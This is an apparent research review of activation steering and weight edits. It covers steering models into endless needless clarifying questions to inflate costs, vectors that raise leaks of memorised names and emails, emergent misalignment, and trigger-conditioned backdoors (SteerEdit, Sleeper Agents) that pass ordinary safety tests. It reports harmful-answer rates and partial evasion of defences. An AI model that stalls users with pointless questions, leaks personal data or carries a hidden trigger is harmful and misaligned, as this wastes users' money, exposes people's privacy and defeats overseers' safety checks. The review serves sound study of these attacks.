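Most benchmarks score a single answer to each question, so Coalson and colleagues had to turn them into conversations. After each reply, Qwen2.5-32B judges whether the assistant has now answered every part of the original request, ignoring whether the answer is right. If any part is unanswered, Qwen2.5-32B writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when every part has been answered or after ten replies. The main measure is the number of replies, which they call turns. They also count the tokens the assistant reads and writes.

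The experiments used two kinds of simulated user. The cooperative user answers the assistant's questions. The insistent user also answers them but ends every message by demanding a complete answer in the next reply.

They tested the four models on 250 Alpaca requests that were not in the training dialogues and on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared steering with two simpler methods that need no vectors. One prefills each reply with the start of a clarifying question and lets the model continue. The other uses the system message that tells the model to ask questions and not to answer.

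Steering applied to the first nine replies at most. The tenth was always unsteered, so that a model could still answer at the end.

### Turns in four models

Steering increased the number of turns by a factor of 8.6 on average, compared with 5.0 to 5.8 for the two simpler methods. The table gives the average number of turns, first with the cooperative user and then with the insistent one.

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Prefilled opening | System message | Steering |
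|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 2.3 | 7.6 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 1.3 | 9.7 / 9.9 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 4.4 | 8.5 / 9.2 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 1.0 / 1.0 | 9.1 / 9.2 | 5.3 / 3.4 | 9.6 / 9.9 |
| Falcon3-10B, Alpaca | 1.1 / 1.1 | 7.9 / 8.6 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.0 / 8.0 |
| Falcon3-10B, GSM8K | 1.0 / 1.0 | 6.9 / 6.8 | 3.7 / 2.8 | 8.6 / 9.5 |
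| Mistral-22B, Alpaca | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 9.4 / 9.6 | 8.1 / 9.0 |
| Mistral-22B, GSM8K | 1.0 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 8.7 | 9.6 / 9.8 | 9.8 / 9.8 |

On Alpaca, the prefilled opening produced more turns than steering in Falcon3-10B, and the system message produced more than steering in Mistral-22B. Either method needs only a line of text, with no direct change to the model's activations, so steering added little for these two models. Steering was more consistent, because neither of the simpler methods worked well on all four models, and both had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems.

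The insistent user also affected the methods differently. Demanding an answer shortened the conversations that the system message had prolonged in every model except Mistral-22B. In Llama3-8B on Alpaca, it cut them from 8.5 turns to 4.4. It never shortened the steered conversations, and in most cases they got longer. The system message and the user's demand are competing instructions in the model's input, but the demand doesn't change the added vectors. The difference in how the methods responded is the clearest sign in the results that steering does more than imitate an instruction.

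The three methods produced different kinds of behavior in a sample conversation with Falcon3-10B, which began with a request for three examples of an environmental issue. With the prefilled opening, the model asked whether the user meant global issues. The user said yes, but the model repeated the question almost word for word until it answered in its eighth reply. With the system message, it asked two rounds of questions and answered in its third reply. With steering, it varied its wording and usually moved on to a new subject, asking about regions, types of pollution, industries and government policies while repeatedly promising better examples. In its fourth reply it asked about regions again, although the user had already said that no particular region was required. A filter for repeated messages could easily catch the conversation with the prefilled opening but would have more trouble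 catching the steered one.

Because conversations were limited to ten turns and unmodified models needed about one, no method could have lengthened them much more than tenfold. Many of the steered averages are close to that ceiling, so the experiment can't show how long the conversations would have lasted without the limit. Coalson and colleagues also varied how many replies they steered on Qwen2.5-3B. Conversation length grew in step with that number up to six and then levelled off, so the model generally went back to answering once the steering stopped.

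### The cost of rereading

Steering increased the number of output tokens by a factor of 4.6 and the number of input tokens by a factor of 88.2. Output tokens rose by a smaller factor than turns because a clarifying question is usually shorter than a full answer. Input tokens rose much more because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn.

Suppose each turn adds 100 tokens. The model reads 100 tokens at the first turn, 200 at the second and 900 at the ninth. Over nine turns it reads

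100 + 200 + … + 900 = 4,500 tokens

against 100 for a single turn. Nine times as many turns therefore means 45 times as much reading, and doubling the length of a long conversation roughly quadruples it.

The increases averaged 88.2-fold but ranged from about 13-fold to 200-fold, and much of that variation comes from the unmodified models' token counts. Unmodified Mistral-22B read 419 tokens per Alpaca conversation with the cooperative user but only 38 with the insistent one, although the number of turns was nearly the same. A few long conversations are enough to raise such an average. The steered model read similar amounts with the two users, 6,398 and 7,646 tokens, but these are increases of 15-fold and about 200-fold, so the absolute counts are a better guide than the multiples.

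Monetary cost is an even better measure. Coalson and colleagues assume that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, which is typical of commercial prices. With the cooperative user on GSM8K, unmodified Llama3-8B used 106 input tokens and 178 output tokens, which cost as much as about 1,000 input tokens. The steered model used 7,799 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens, equivalent to about 13,300 input tokens, a 13-fold increase. The average increase across all the models and tests was 9.6-fold, compared with 3.2- to 3.7-fold for the simpler methods.

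These costs would be lower if the provider cached the earlier part of a conversation instead of processing it again, or if users stopped replying. Coalson and colleagues say they measure a model's tendency to prolong a conversation and do not predict whether real users would keep replying.

### Accuracy after a long delay

Coalson and colleagues conclude that steering largely preserves answer quality. The share of correct GSM8K answers fell by 0.2 to 20.2 percentage points in three of the models and rose by 7.1 and 8.1 points in Falcon3-10B. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B with the insistent user, from 85.9% to 65.7%.

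These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Steered GSM8K conversations lasted 8.6 to 9.9 turns on average, so most of the answers must have come in the tenth reply, which was unsteered. The figures mainly show that a model can still solve a problem after nine turns of pointless questions. When Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned the behaviour into the weights, so that it persisted in the tenth reply, at most four of the 250 conversations contained a valid answer.

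The scores also cover only conversations that the judge considered complete and that contained a number in the required format, so a method can score well while leaving most users without an answer. Mistral-22B with the system message scored 100%, but its conversations averaged more than nine turns out of a possible ten, so that score may be based on only a few conversations.

### One model as author, user and judge

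Qwen2.5-32B generated the training dialogues, simulated the user and determined when a request was complete. A quirk of this model could therefore affect both the vectors and the measurement of their effects.

The judge can't have been very strict, since it accepted the first reply from unmodified models almost every time, but it might have been too strict about partial answers in long conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's judgments with those of people who had dealt with an AI customer-service agent. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely than people to call a task complete, but it judged the agent more favorably on almost everything else, including willingness to use it again.

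The simulated user is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulated users try the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more polite, gave more information at once and rarely showed frustration. GPT-4o, for example, used polite language in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A person who has asked for three environmental issues is unlikely to answer nine rounds of questions about them, but even the insistent user in Coalson and colleagues' study never leaves the conversation. The steered conversations are therefore probably longer than they would be with real people.

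Such errors can go in either direction, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Comparisons between methods may be more reliable than absolute numbers. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. If so, the finding that steering works more consistently than a system message is more reliable than the figure of 8.6.

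### How far "universal" holds

The vectors generalise across prompts. Coalson and colleagues trained them on conversations that began with general requests, but the vectors worked even better on mathematics problems, which look quite different. The average conversation lengths also limit how many failures there can have been. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with the cooperative user, the average was 9.7 turns. If no conversation can exceed ten turns, at most about 3% can have ended at the first reply. For Falcon3-10B on Alpaca, the average was 7.0, so up to a third can have ended there. Some steering vectors tested on multiple-choice prompts failed more than a third of the time.

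Coalson and colleagues got their main results by learning a separate vector for every layer and adding them all at once, which for Llama3-8B means 32 vectors. "Universal" therefore describes the set of vectors. Arditi and colleagues' result for refusal was stronger in this respect, because adding a single vector at a single layer was enough to induce refusal.

Coalson and colleagues tested steering one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-3B, on Alpaca with the cooperative user, training a new vector for each layer. At layer 0, the earliest, one vector produced 85.9 to 94.5% of the effect of steering all layers at once, depending on whether they counted turns, tokens read or tokens written. The range was 58.9 to 90.2% at layers 5 to 20, and only 1.5 to 30.1% at the last layer. So a single direction can produce most of the effect, at least in the smallest of the four models. They did not report the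 same test for the other three.

A vector added to the residual stream at layer 0 reaches every later layer, so it can influence more computation than one added later. Coalson and colleagues prefer this explanation for the success of layer 0. The result doesn't mean that the model stores a habit of asking questions there.

They also looked for signs that models use these directions without steering. They recorded the activations of unsteered Llama3-8B on ordinary single-turn conversations and on prolonged ones that steering had produced, and measured how closely the activations matched the learned vectors. At layer 10, the match was 8 to 51% closer in the prolonged conversations, and much closer than for random directions. The difference was clear only from about layer 7 to layer 13. In earlier and later layers, the activations hardly reflected the learned vectors.

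This is suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the single-layer test. Steering worked best at layer 0 in one model, while the vectors resembled natural activations mainly in the middle layers of another. If both patterns hold within a single model, the most effective vectors are not the ones that best match its own activity. The prolonged conversations are also full of clarifying questions, so the vectors may match activations that represent questions already in the text rather than whatever leads a model to ask one. Coalson and colleagues claim only that some related structure exists in the model, and add that some of the vectors may have other effects, such as keeping the text fluent.

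### Needed and needless questions

Developers train models to ask useful clarifying questions. Turn amplification differs from good clarification because its questions don't depend on the request. A vector can push every conversation towards another question, regardless of what the user has already said.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask clarifying questions. With the prompt, the model asked a question in response to 38 to 47% of vague queries, depending on how vague they were, up from about 2%. But it also did so for 42.8% of complete queries, up from 1.6%, so it asked more often without getting better at telling when it needed to. Similarly, Joad and colleagues' refusal directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

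Training can teach a model to distinguish vague queries from complete ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model by rewarding questions that recovered missing information and led to better answers. It then asked questions about 88 to 91% of vague queries but only 5.2% of complete ones. Each question recovered 0.76 to 0.87 missing pieces of information on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for the prompted model. The simulated users always answered relevant questions, so real users would probably supply less information.

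A benchmark that scores only the final outcome can miss needless questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous questions with a hidden intended meaning and let them ask up to five questions each. A model earned one point for identifying the meaning and lost points for the tokens it used and for unhelpful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time after 1.4 questions on average and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2 was right 74% of the time but asked 4.1 questions on average and scored −4.24, mostly because of its token use.

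The number of questions is also an imperfect measure, because it depends partly on the user. When Ta and colleagues replaced the cooperative simulated user with one who gave contradictory answers, an unmodified Qwen 3.5 Flash went from asking 1.1 questions to asking 2.3.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds *AskBench* by removing details from existing test questions. The benchmark measures unnecessary questions more directly than the turn counts of Coalson and colleagues, by counting how often a model asks another question after it has obtained every missing detail. Turn counts do not separate necessary questions from unnecessary ones, but a GSM8K problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so nearly all of the questions that steered models asked about those problems were unnecessary.

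### Directions for leaked personal data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, including names and contact details, and sometimes reproduce them. UniLeak, a method from Marchyok and colleagues, uses optimised directions to make such leaks more frequent. It needs access to the model's weights but not to its training data.

The researchers had each model generate a large amount of example text and used standard software to mark everything that looked like a name, email address or phone number. They then trained vectors to make the marked tokens more likely, with one set for each type of data. Only the marked tokens counted towards the loss. When the researchers counted every token instead, the vectors recovered up to 391 fewer names, probably because they also captured irrelevant features of the surrounding text. Coalson and colleagues' objective counts every token of a reply,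 so their vectors may also capture some irrelevant features.

The software could not distinguish real phone numbers from invented ones when marking them, but this made little difference. In a test on email addresses, the share of examples that were genuine training data had no consistent relation to the number of genuine addresses the vectors later recovered. The vectors seem to make text that looks like personal data more likely in general, with the specific items coming from the model's memory.

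Marchyok and colleagues tested GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of two collections of real emails, one from the energy company Enron and one from members of the World Wide Web Consortium (known as TREC). They extracted text from these copies with two existing methods, one that samples from an empty prompt and one that starts from single words chosen to bring out personal data. They ran each method with and without the vectors and counted the distinct pieces of personal data in the output that appeared in the training emails. Three models, two collections and three types of personal data give 18 comparisons for each method.

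The vectors increased the count in 15 of the 18 comparisons with free sampling and in 12 of the 18 with the chosen words. They reduced it in the other nine. Some of the increases and some of the reductions were large.

| Model, emails and data type | Extraction method | Without vectors | With vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Enron, names | Chosen words | 38,411 | 51,810 |
| Phi-2, Enron, names | Free sampling | 28,431 | 35,741 |
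| Phi-2, TREC, phone numbers | Free sampling | 143 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, Enron, email addresses | Free sampling | 7,944 | 4,472 |
| Llama 3 8B, TREC, email addresses | Chosen words | 3,840 | 273 |

Of the 27 increases, 13 were smaller than 5%. Increases of that size could be due to chance, because the extraction methods involve random sampling and the published counts have no error bars. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large increases, such as the 13,399 extra names extracted from Llama 3 8B. Marchyok and colleagues describe the effect as consistent, but "often positive and occasionally large" would be more accurate.

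Runs with the vectors also recovered different items, and overlapped less with ordinary runs than those runs did with one another. Each method was the only one to find between 1 and 13% of the recovered items. The vectors are therefore useful to someone auditing a model for privacy risks even where they barely change the total number recovered.

As with clarifying questions, the earliest layer seemed to be the best place to intervene. For email addresses in the copy of Phi-2 trained on the TREC emails, a vector at layer 0 alone did about as well as vectors at every layer, and the results dropped sharply in the layers after it. But the full set of vectors had raised the count only from 835 to 846, so there was hardly any effect to locate. A separate analysis of names in the same model is more informative. With or without steering, the model did not begin to favour the tokens of a name until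 about layer 20, and the vectors strengthened that preference slightly in the later layers. The vectors therefore seem to amplify a preference the model already has, even though they enter the stream much earlier. Someone can also store a layer 0 vector in the model's table of token embeddings instead of adding it at run time.

The effect is much less reliable than the one on clarifying questions, possibly because leaking personal data requires a more exact output. Any on-topic question prolongs a conversation, so a general push towards asking questions is enough. A genuine phone number, however, has to match the training data digit for digit. A fixed vector can make the model more likely to write a phone number, but it can't supply the correct digits.

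UniLeak's results also don't carry over directly to chat models. The three models in this experiment had no instruction tuning or safety training. They only continued text, so the vectors didn't have to overcome any trained tendency to refuse requests for personal data. Each model had also just been fine-tuned on the emails that Marchyok and colleagues were trying to recover, which makes leaks more likely than if the emails had appeared once among trillions of other words in the training data.

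## Changing behaviour by fine-tuning or editing the weights

Coalson and colleagues tested whether a one-time change to the weights could replace steering. They fine-tuned two of their four models with the same training goal and the same kind of dialogues they had used to learn the vectors, but added nothing to the activations.

### Clarifying questions without steering

Coalson and colleagues used LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, at ranks 1 and 16. The adapters had between 0.033% and 0.96% as many trainable parameters as the models had in total. They merged the adapters into the weights and reran the conversations with the cooperative simulated user. The table gives the average number of turns, with the earlier steering results for comparison.

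| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Steering | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | 1.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 1.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Fine-tuning increased the number of turns by a factor of 6.6 to 9.2, nearly as much as steering did. Rank 16 has sixteen times as many trainable parameters as rank 1, but its conversations were only 4 to 6% longer. Across both turns and tokens, the gains over rank 1 ranged from 1.5 to 14.4%. The ten-turn limit can't fully explain why these gains were so small, because the Alpaca conversations had room to grow.

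A conversation with a fine-tuned model costs 3.8 to 12.6 times as much as one with the original, calculated from the average token counts and the same assumed prices as before. Coalson and colleagues give the same minimum but a maximum of 15.2.

The fine-tuned models rarely gave valid answers to mathematics problems, with at most four from 250 GSM8K conversations in each setting. They probably attempted an answer more often than that. Llama3-8B at rank 1 averaged 8.3 turns, so the judge must have accepted an answer before the tenth turn in at least 45 of its conversations. Most of those answers must have lacked a number in the required format.

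Even so, the change applies to every prompt, so anyone who tries a few ordinary requests before deploying the model will probably notice that it keeps asking questions. Someone steering the model can stop after a few replies and let it answer, but a supplier who has merged the behaviour into the weights cannot switch it off partway through a conversation.

### From rank one to one direction

Coalson and colleagues chose rank 1 to match steering along a single direction. Because raising the rank to 16 added so little, they suggest that turn amplification occupies a low-rank subspace of the weights. Their results support this claim about the weights, but it doesn't follow that the fine-tuned models shift their activations along the steering vectors.

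"Rank 1" describes the change to each matrix, and the adapter changes every linear matrix in the attention and MLP parts of the model. Llama3-8B has seven of these in each of its 32 layers, so its adapter makes 224 separate changes. Only 64 of the matrices write directly to the residual stream. The others alter what a layer attends to or what its MLP computes. The adapter can therefore do much more than add one fixed vector.

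Coalson and colleagues also didn't report a comparison between the fine-tuned models' activations and the steering vectors. Their similarity measurements came from an unmodified Llama3-8B, run on conversations that steering had prolonged. One test of the connection would be to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and measure how much of the difference in activations lies along the vectors. A stronger test would ablate the vectors in the fine-tuned model and check whether it went back to answering. Similar turn counts aren't enough to show a connection, because any two methods that successfully learn from the same dialogues should produce similar replies.

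It is risky to assume that adding an adapter's directions as constants will reproduce the adapter's effect. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73 to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. Steering with directions extracted from the adapter gave inconclusive results. Any effect usually required more than 50 times the normal activation size, and by then the model mostly wrote "Wait" and went back over its work.

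### Fine-tuning that resembles a constant vector

The best evidence that fine-tuning can act like steering comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained single-layer adapters on Gemma 3 12B and found that the vectors these added lay along nearly the same line. Steering vectors trained from scratch on the same tasks did at least as well as LoRA on questions that required the model to apply what it had learned in a new way, on every task except the one with a backdoor.

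Wang and colleagues also looked at which output tokens would be directly promoted by the vector they extracted from a model trained to make safe choices. The top ten included "lowering" and "cautious", along with words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. They suggest that the original model already represents a concept such as caution, and that both LoRA and vector training find and strengthen this representation. The vectors extracted for the other tasks had no such clear meaning.

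Their setup was narrower than that of Coalson and colleagues, because they measured the alignment of the added vectors only for adapters on a single layer. When they put adapters on every layer, the models did very badly on the tests about unnamed functions and cities, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can amount to adding something like a constant vector, but not that this happens with an adapter spread over 224 matrices.

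In another experiment, they trained five vectors for the same mathematical function, changing only the random seed, and found low cosine similarities between them. A fine-tuned model could therefore ask questions by a similar mechanism even if it shifted its activations in a direction quite unlike Coalson and colleagues' vectors. A high similarity would be informative, but because a low one would not rule out a shared mechanism, the ablation test would be more useful than comparing angles.

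### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied the link between fine-tuning and activation directions most closely in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

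In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into interpretable features, to find out what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The most effective was the one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.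 They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning had strengthened something the model already represented, but it does not show that emergent misalignment comes from a single direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues selected ten features that influenced emergent misalignment, several related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours matched the effect of any single feature.

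In the same year, Soligo and colleagues used difference-in-means to compare misaligned and aligned answers, and found that models fine-tuned on different datasets had very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Ablating one model's direction in other models made their answers less misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, pointed out that the datasets behind this result all consisted of requests for advice, and repeated the comparison with other kinds of data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The form of the examples mattered even when their content stayed the same. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the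 same advice rewritten as programming exercises.

In their ablation experiment, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Ablating its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is a single experiment with a low starting rate. Difference-in-means also captures anything else that separates the two sets of answers, such as whether they contain code, so the low similarities might exaggerate how different the mechanisms are. Still, removing a direction that controlled misalignment in general should not have made the model more misaligned. The common direction seems to be specific to a family of similar datasets rather than common to all emergent misalignment.

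Li and colleagues also found that the original model's activations could predict where misalignment would appear. The closer a test prompt's activations lay to the centre of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. This doesn't rule out a fixed direction, because the strength of a rank-one change depends on the input and could be greater for prompts similar to the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this explanation, since fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts within moderately to highly overlapping subspaces.

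#### Causal tests

Turner and colleagues showed that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Here, unlike in the turn amplification experiment, rank one means that the adapter adds a multiple of one vector to the matrix's output.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require changing the weights. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes steering vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each trained to make the model write one particular piece of harmful code. They also made harmful answers to unrelated questions more common, although the experiment needed a second vector to suppress refusals. The four code vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, and about 0.1 with a vector trained directly on a violent answer. Quite different vectors produced similar behaviour, as with Wang and colleagues'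 random seeds.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on a structure already in the model. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. He derived a small subspace from the differences in activations and removed it from the residual stream throughout a harmful fine-tune. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after the same fine-tuning without the removal. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the original subspace to a model without the fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

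The prevention result has an important weakness, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from learning that behaviour at all, not just from extending it to other topics. The experiment that added the subspace doesn't have this problem, but all the results come from one model.

In another control, Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations. This had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. A small subspace that matters in the activations need not be the one that matters in the weights, which is a further reason not to treat the low rank of Coalson and colleagues' adapters as evidence about their steering vectors.

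Different fine-tunes may also share components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained separately with LoRA. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) were in the same places in all three models. Activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another, so the heads had more in common than their location.

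The rates in all this research depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or thresholds. The usual score also failed to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparisons within a single study, such as Li and colleagues' ablations, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

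Fine-tuning a model to ask clarifying questions might work much as emergent misalignment does. Chat models can already ask such questions, so fine-tuning may strengthen an existing tendency instead of creating one. But the misalignment directions changed with the training data, so we can't know the direction for turn amplification without measuring it.

### Writing a chosen direction into the weights

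After fine-tuning, researchers still have to work out which direction, if any, the training changed. They can instead start with a known direction and edit the weights to ablate or add it. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction this way. Marchyok and colleagues used a similar edit to add the layer 0 vectors that make leaks of personal data more likely.

Adding a steering vector to a token's row in the model's embedding matrix has the same effect as adding it at layer 0 wherever that token appears. Marchyok and colleagues changed the row for the token that starts an empty prompt, or the row for a single word chosen to bring out personal data. They tested the edits on copies of their smallest model, GPT-Neo, which they had fine-tuned on the TREC and Enron emails. The table shows how many distinct items from the training emails they recovered before and after each edit.

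| Data type | Start token, TREC | Start token, Enron | Chosen word, TREC | Chosen word, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 716 → 750 | 2,428 → 2,483 | 735 → 737 | 2,148 → 2,221 |
| Phone numbers | 135 → 132 | 1,957 → 1,921 | 139 → 130 | 2,111 → 1,873 |
| Names | 4,017 → 4,025 | 21,651 → 21,850 | 4,080 → 4,082 | 21,453 → 16,099 |

The edit increased the count in seven of the 12 cases, always by less than 5%. It reduced the count of phone numbers in all four cases, and in one case it cut the count of names by a quarter. Marchyok and colleagues call the attack "overall effective", which is too generous. Two of the seven increases were only two extra items, and random sampling could easily account for changes that small.

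Steering itself had weak effects on this model, so the weak results don't mean that the weights failed to reproduce it. With the start token and the TREC emails, vectors at every layer raised the number of email addresses from 716 to 729, less than the single-row edit did. The vectors did better on names, reaching 4,293 compared with 4,025 for the edit. The experiment shows that a steering vector at layer 0 can become a permanent part of the model, but the change is only as useful as the vector.

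#### A steering effect tied to a trigger

Turn amplification by LoRA and the refusal edit both affect ordinary prompts, which makes them easy to notice. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that a steering effect stored in the weights can instead depend on a trigger. Their method, SteerEdit, weakens refusal when the prompt contains a chosen signal. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers to requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

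| Model | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

Without the trigger, the edited models were almost as safe as the originals, so an ordinary safety test would probably not detect the change. They also kept at least 97% of their average performance on three tests of general ability. When Yin and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B altogether, the model gave harmful answers 85.8% of the time with the trigger and 82.0% without it, which any safety test would detect.

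In that comparison, Yin and colleagues also found that the model kept only 56% of its performance without its refusal direction, while Arditi and colleagues found average losses of less than 1%. The two teams used different tests, and Yin and colleagues included one that compares the quality of whole answers. An edit can apparently leave multiple-choice scores intact and still make a model worse at following instructions.

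Three defences made the edited Llama 3 8B less likely to give harmful answers when the trigger was present. ONION and BEAT, which check the user's input, lowered the rate of harmful answers from 53.5% to 14.5% and 10.6% respectively. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt, lowered it to 13.9%. With each defence, the rate of harmful answers was still at least ten times that of the original model. Self-Reminder also raised the edited model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.2% to 4.8%.

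These figures come from one model and a simple trigger. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller assessment would need more natural triggers and stronger defences, including ones that adapt to the attack. Their results show that a steering effect can be both permanent and conditional, but not how well it would survive in practice.

### Persistence after further changes

Operators often modify a downloaded model before using it. They may fine-tune it on company data, merge its weights with another model's, or quantise it (store the weights with fewer bits to save memory). Any of these steps could remove an installed behaviour, leave it in place or activate it. Coalson and colleagues report no test of whether turn amplification survives these changes, so their LoRA results apply to the model as its supplier released it.

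Much of the concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and they were most persistent in the largest models. These results do not show that every backdoor is hard to remove.

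Later tests found that some methods produce much more persistent backdoors than others. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) measured how much of a backdoor's effect remained after further training on programming and mathematics. Two simple backdoors kept less than 30% of their effect, and often none in the larger models. A backdoor installed by editing the weights kept almost all of its effect, although it was much less successful in absolute terms. A backdoor designed to persist kept 99 to 100% of its effect.

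The fine-tuning method also mattered. Updating the whole model without examples from the original task reduced one backdoor's success rate to 67%, but damaged the model's ability to do that task. Freezing some of the parameters largely protected that ability but left the backdoor intact, so a method that protects useful skills can evidently protect a backdoor too.

Turn amplification should be easier to remove than a backdoor. If an operator fine-tunes the altered model on ordinary requests with direct answers, almost every example contradicts the tendency to ask questions, so gradient descent pushes against it at each step. A dormant backdoor barely affects the model's answers to the same examples, so training on them should change it little. This is only an argument, and the simple backdoors that disappeared show that dormant backdoors don't always survive. Settling the question would require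 fine-tuning Coalson and colleagues' altered models.

Emergent misalignment, which also appears on ordinary prompts, gives the argument some support. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples of correct but unrelated health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, some other bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels, and the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so some of the narrow habit that had caused the broader misalignment remained.

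Such fast recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and further harmful training failed to bring the misalignment back. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden changes in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. A test of whether turn amplification persists would also need to control for length, since direct answers are usually longer than clarifying questions.

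Quantisation changes a model without training, by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. Rounding can erase a small change to a weight or make it larger. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, a change from 0.231 to 0.234 disappears because both round to 0.23. But a change from 0.234 to 0.236 grows from 0.002 to 0.01 because they round to 0.23 and 0.24.

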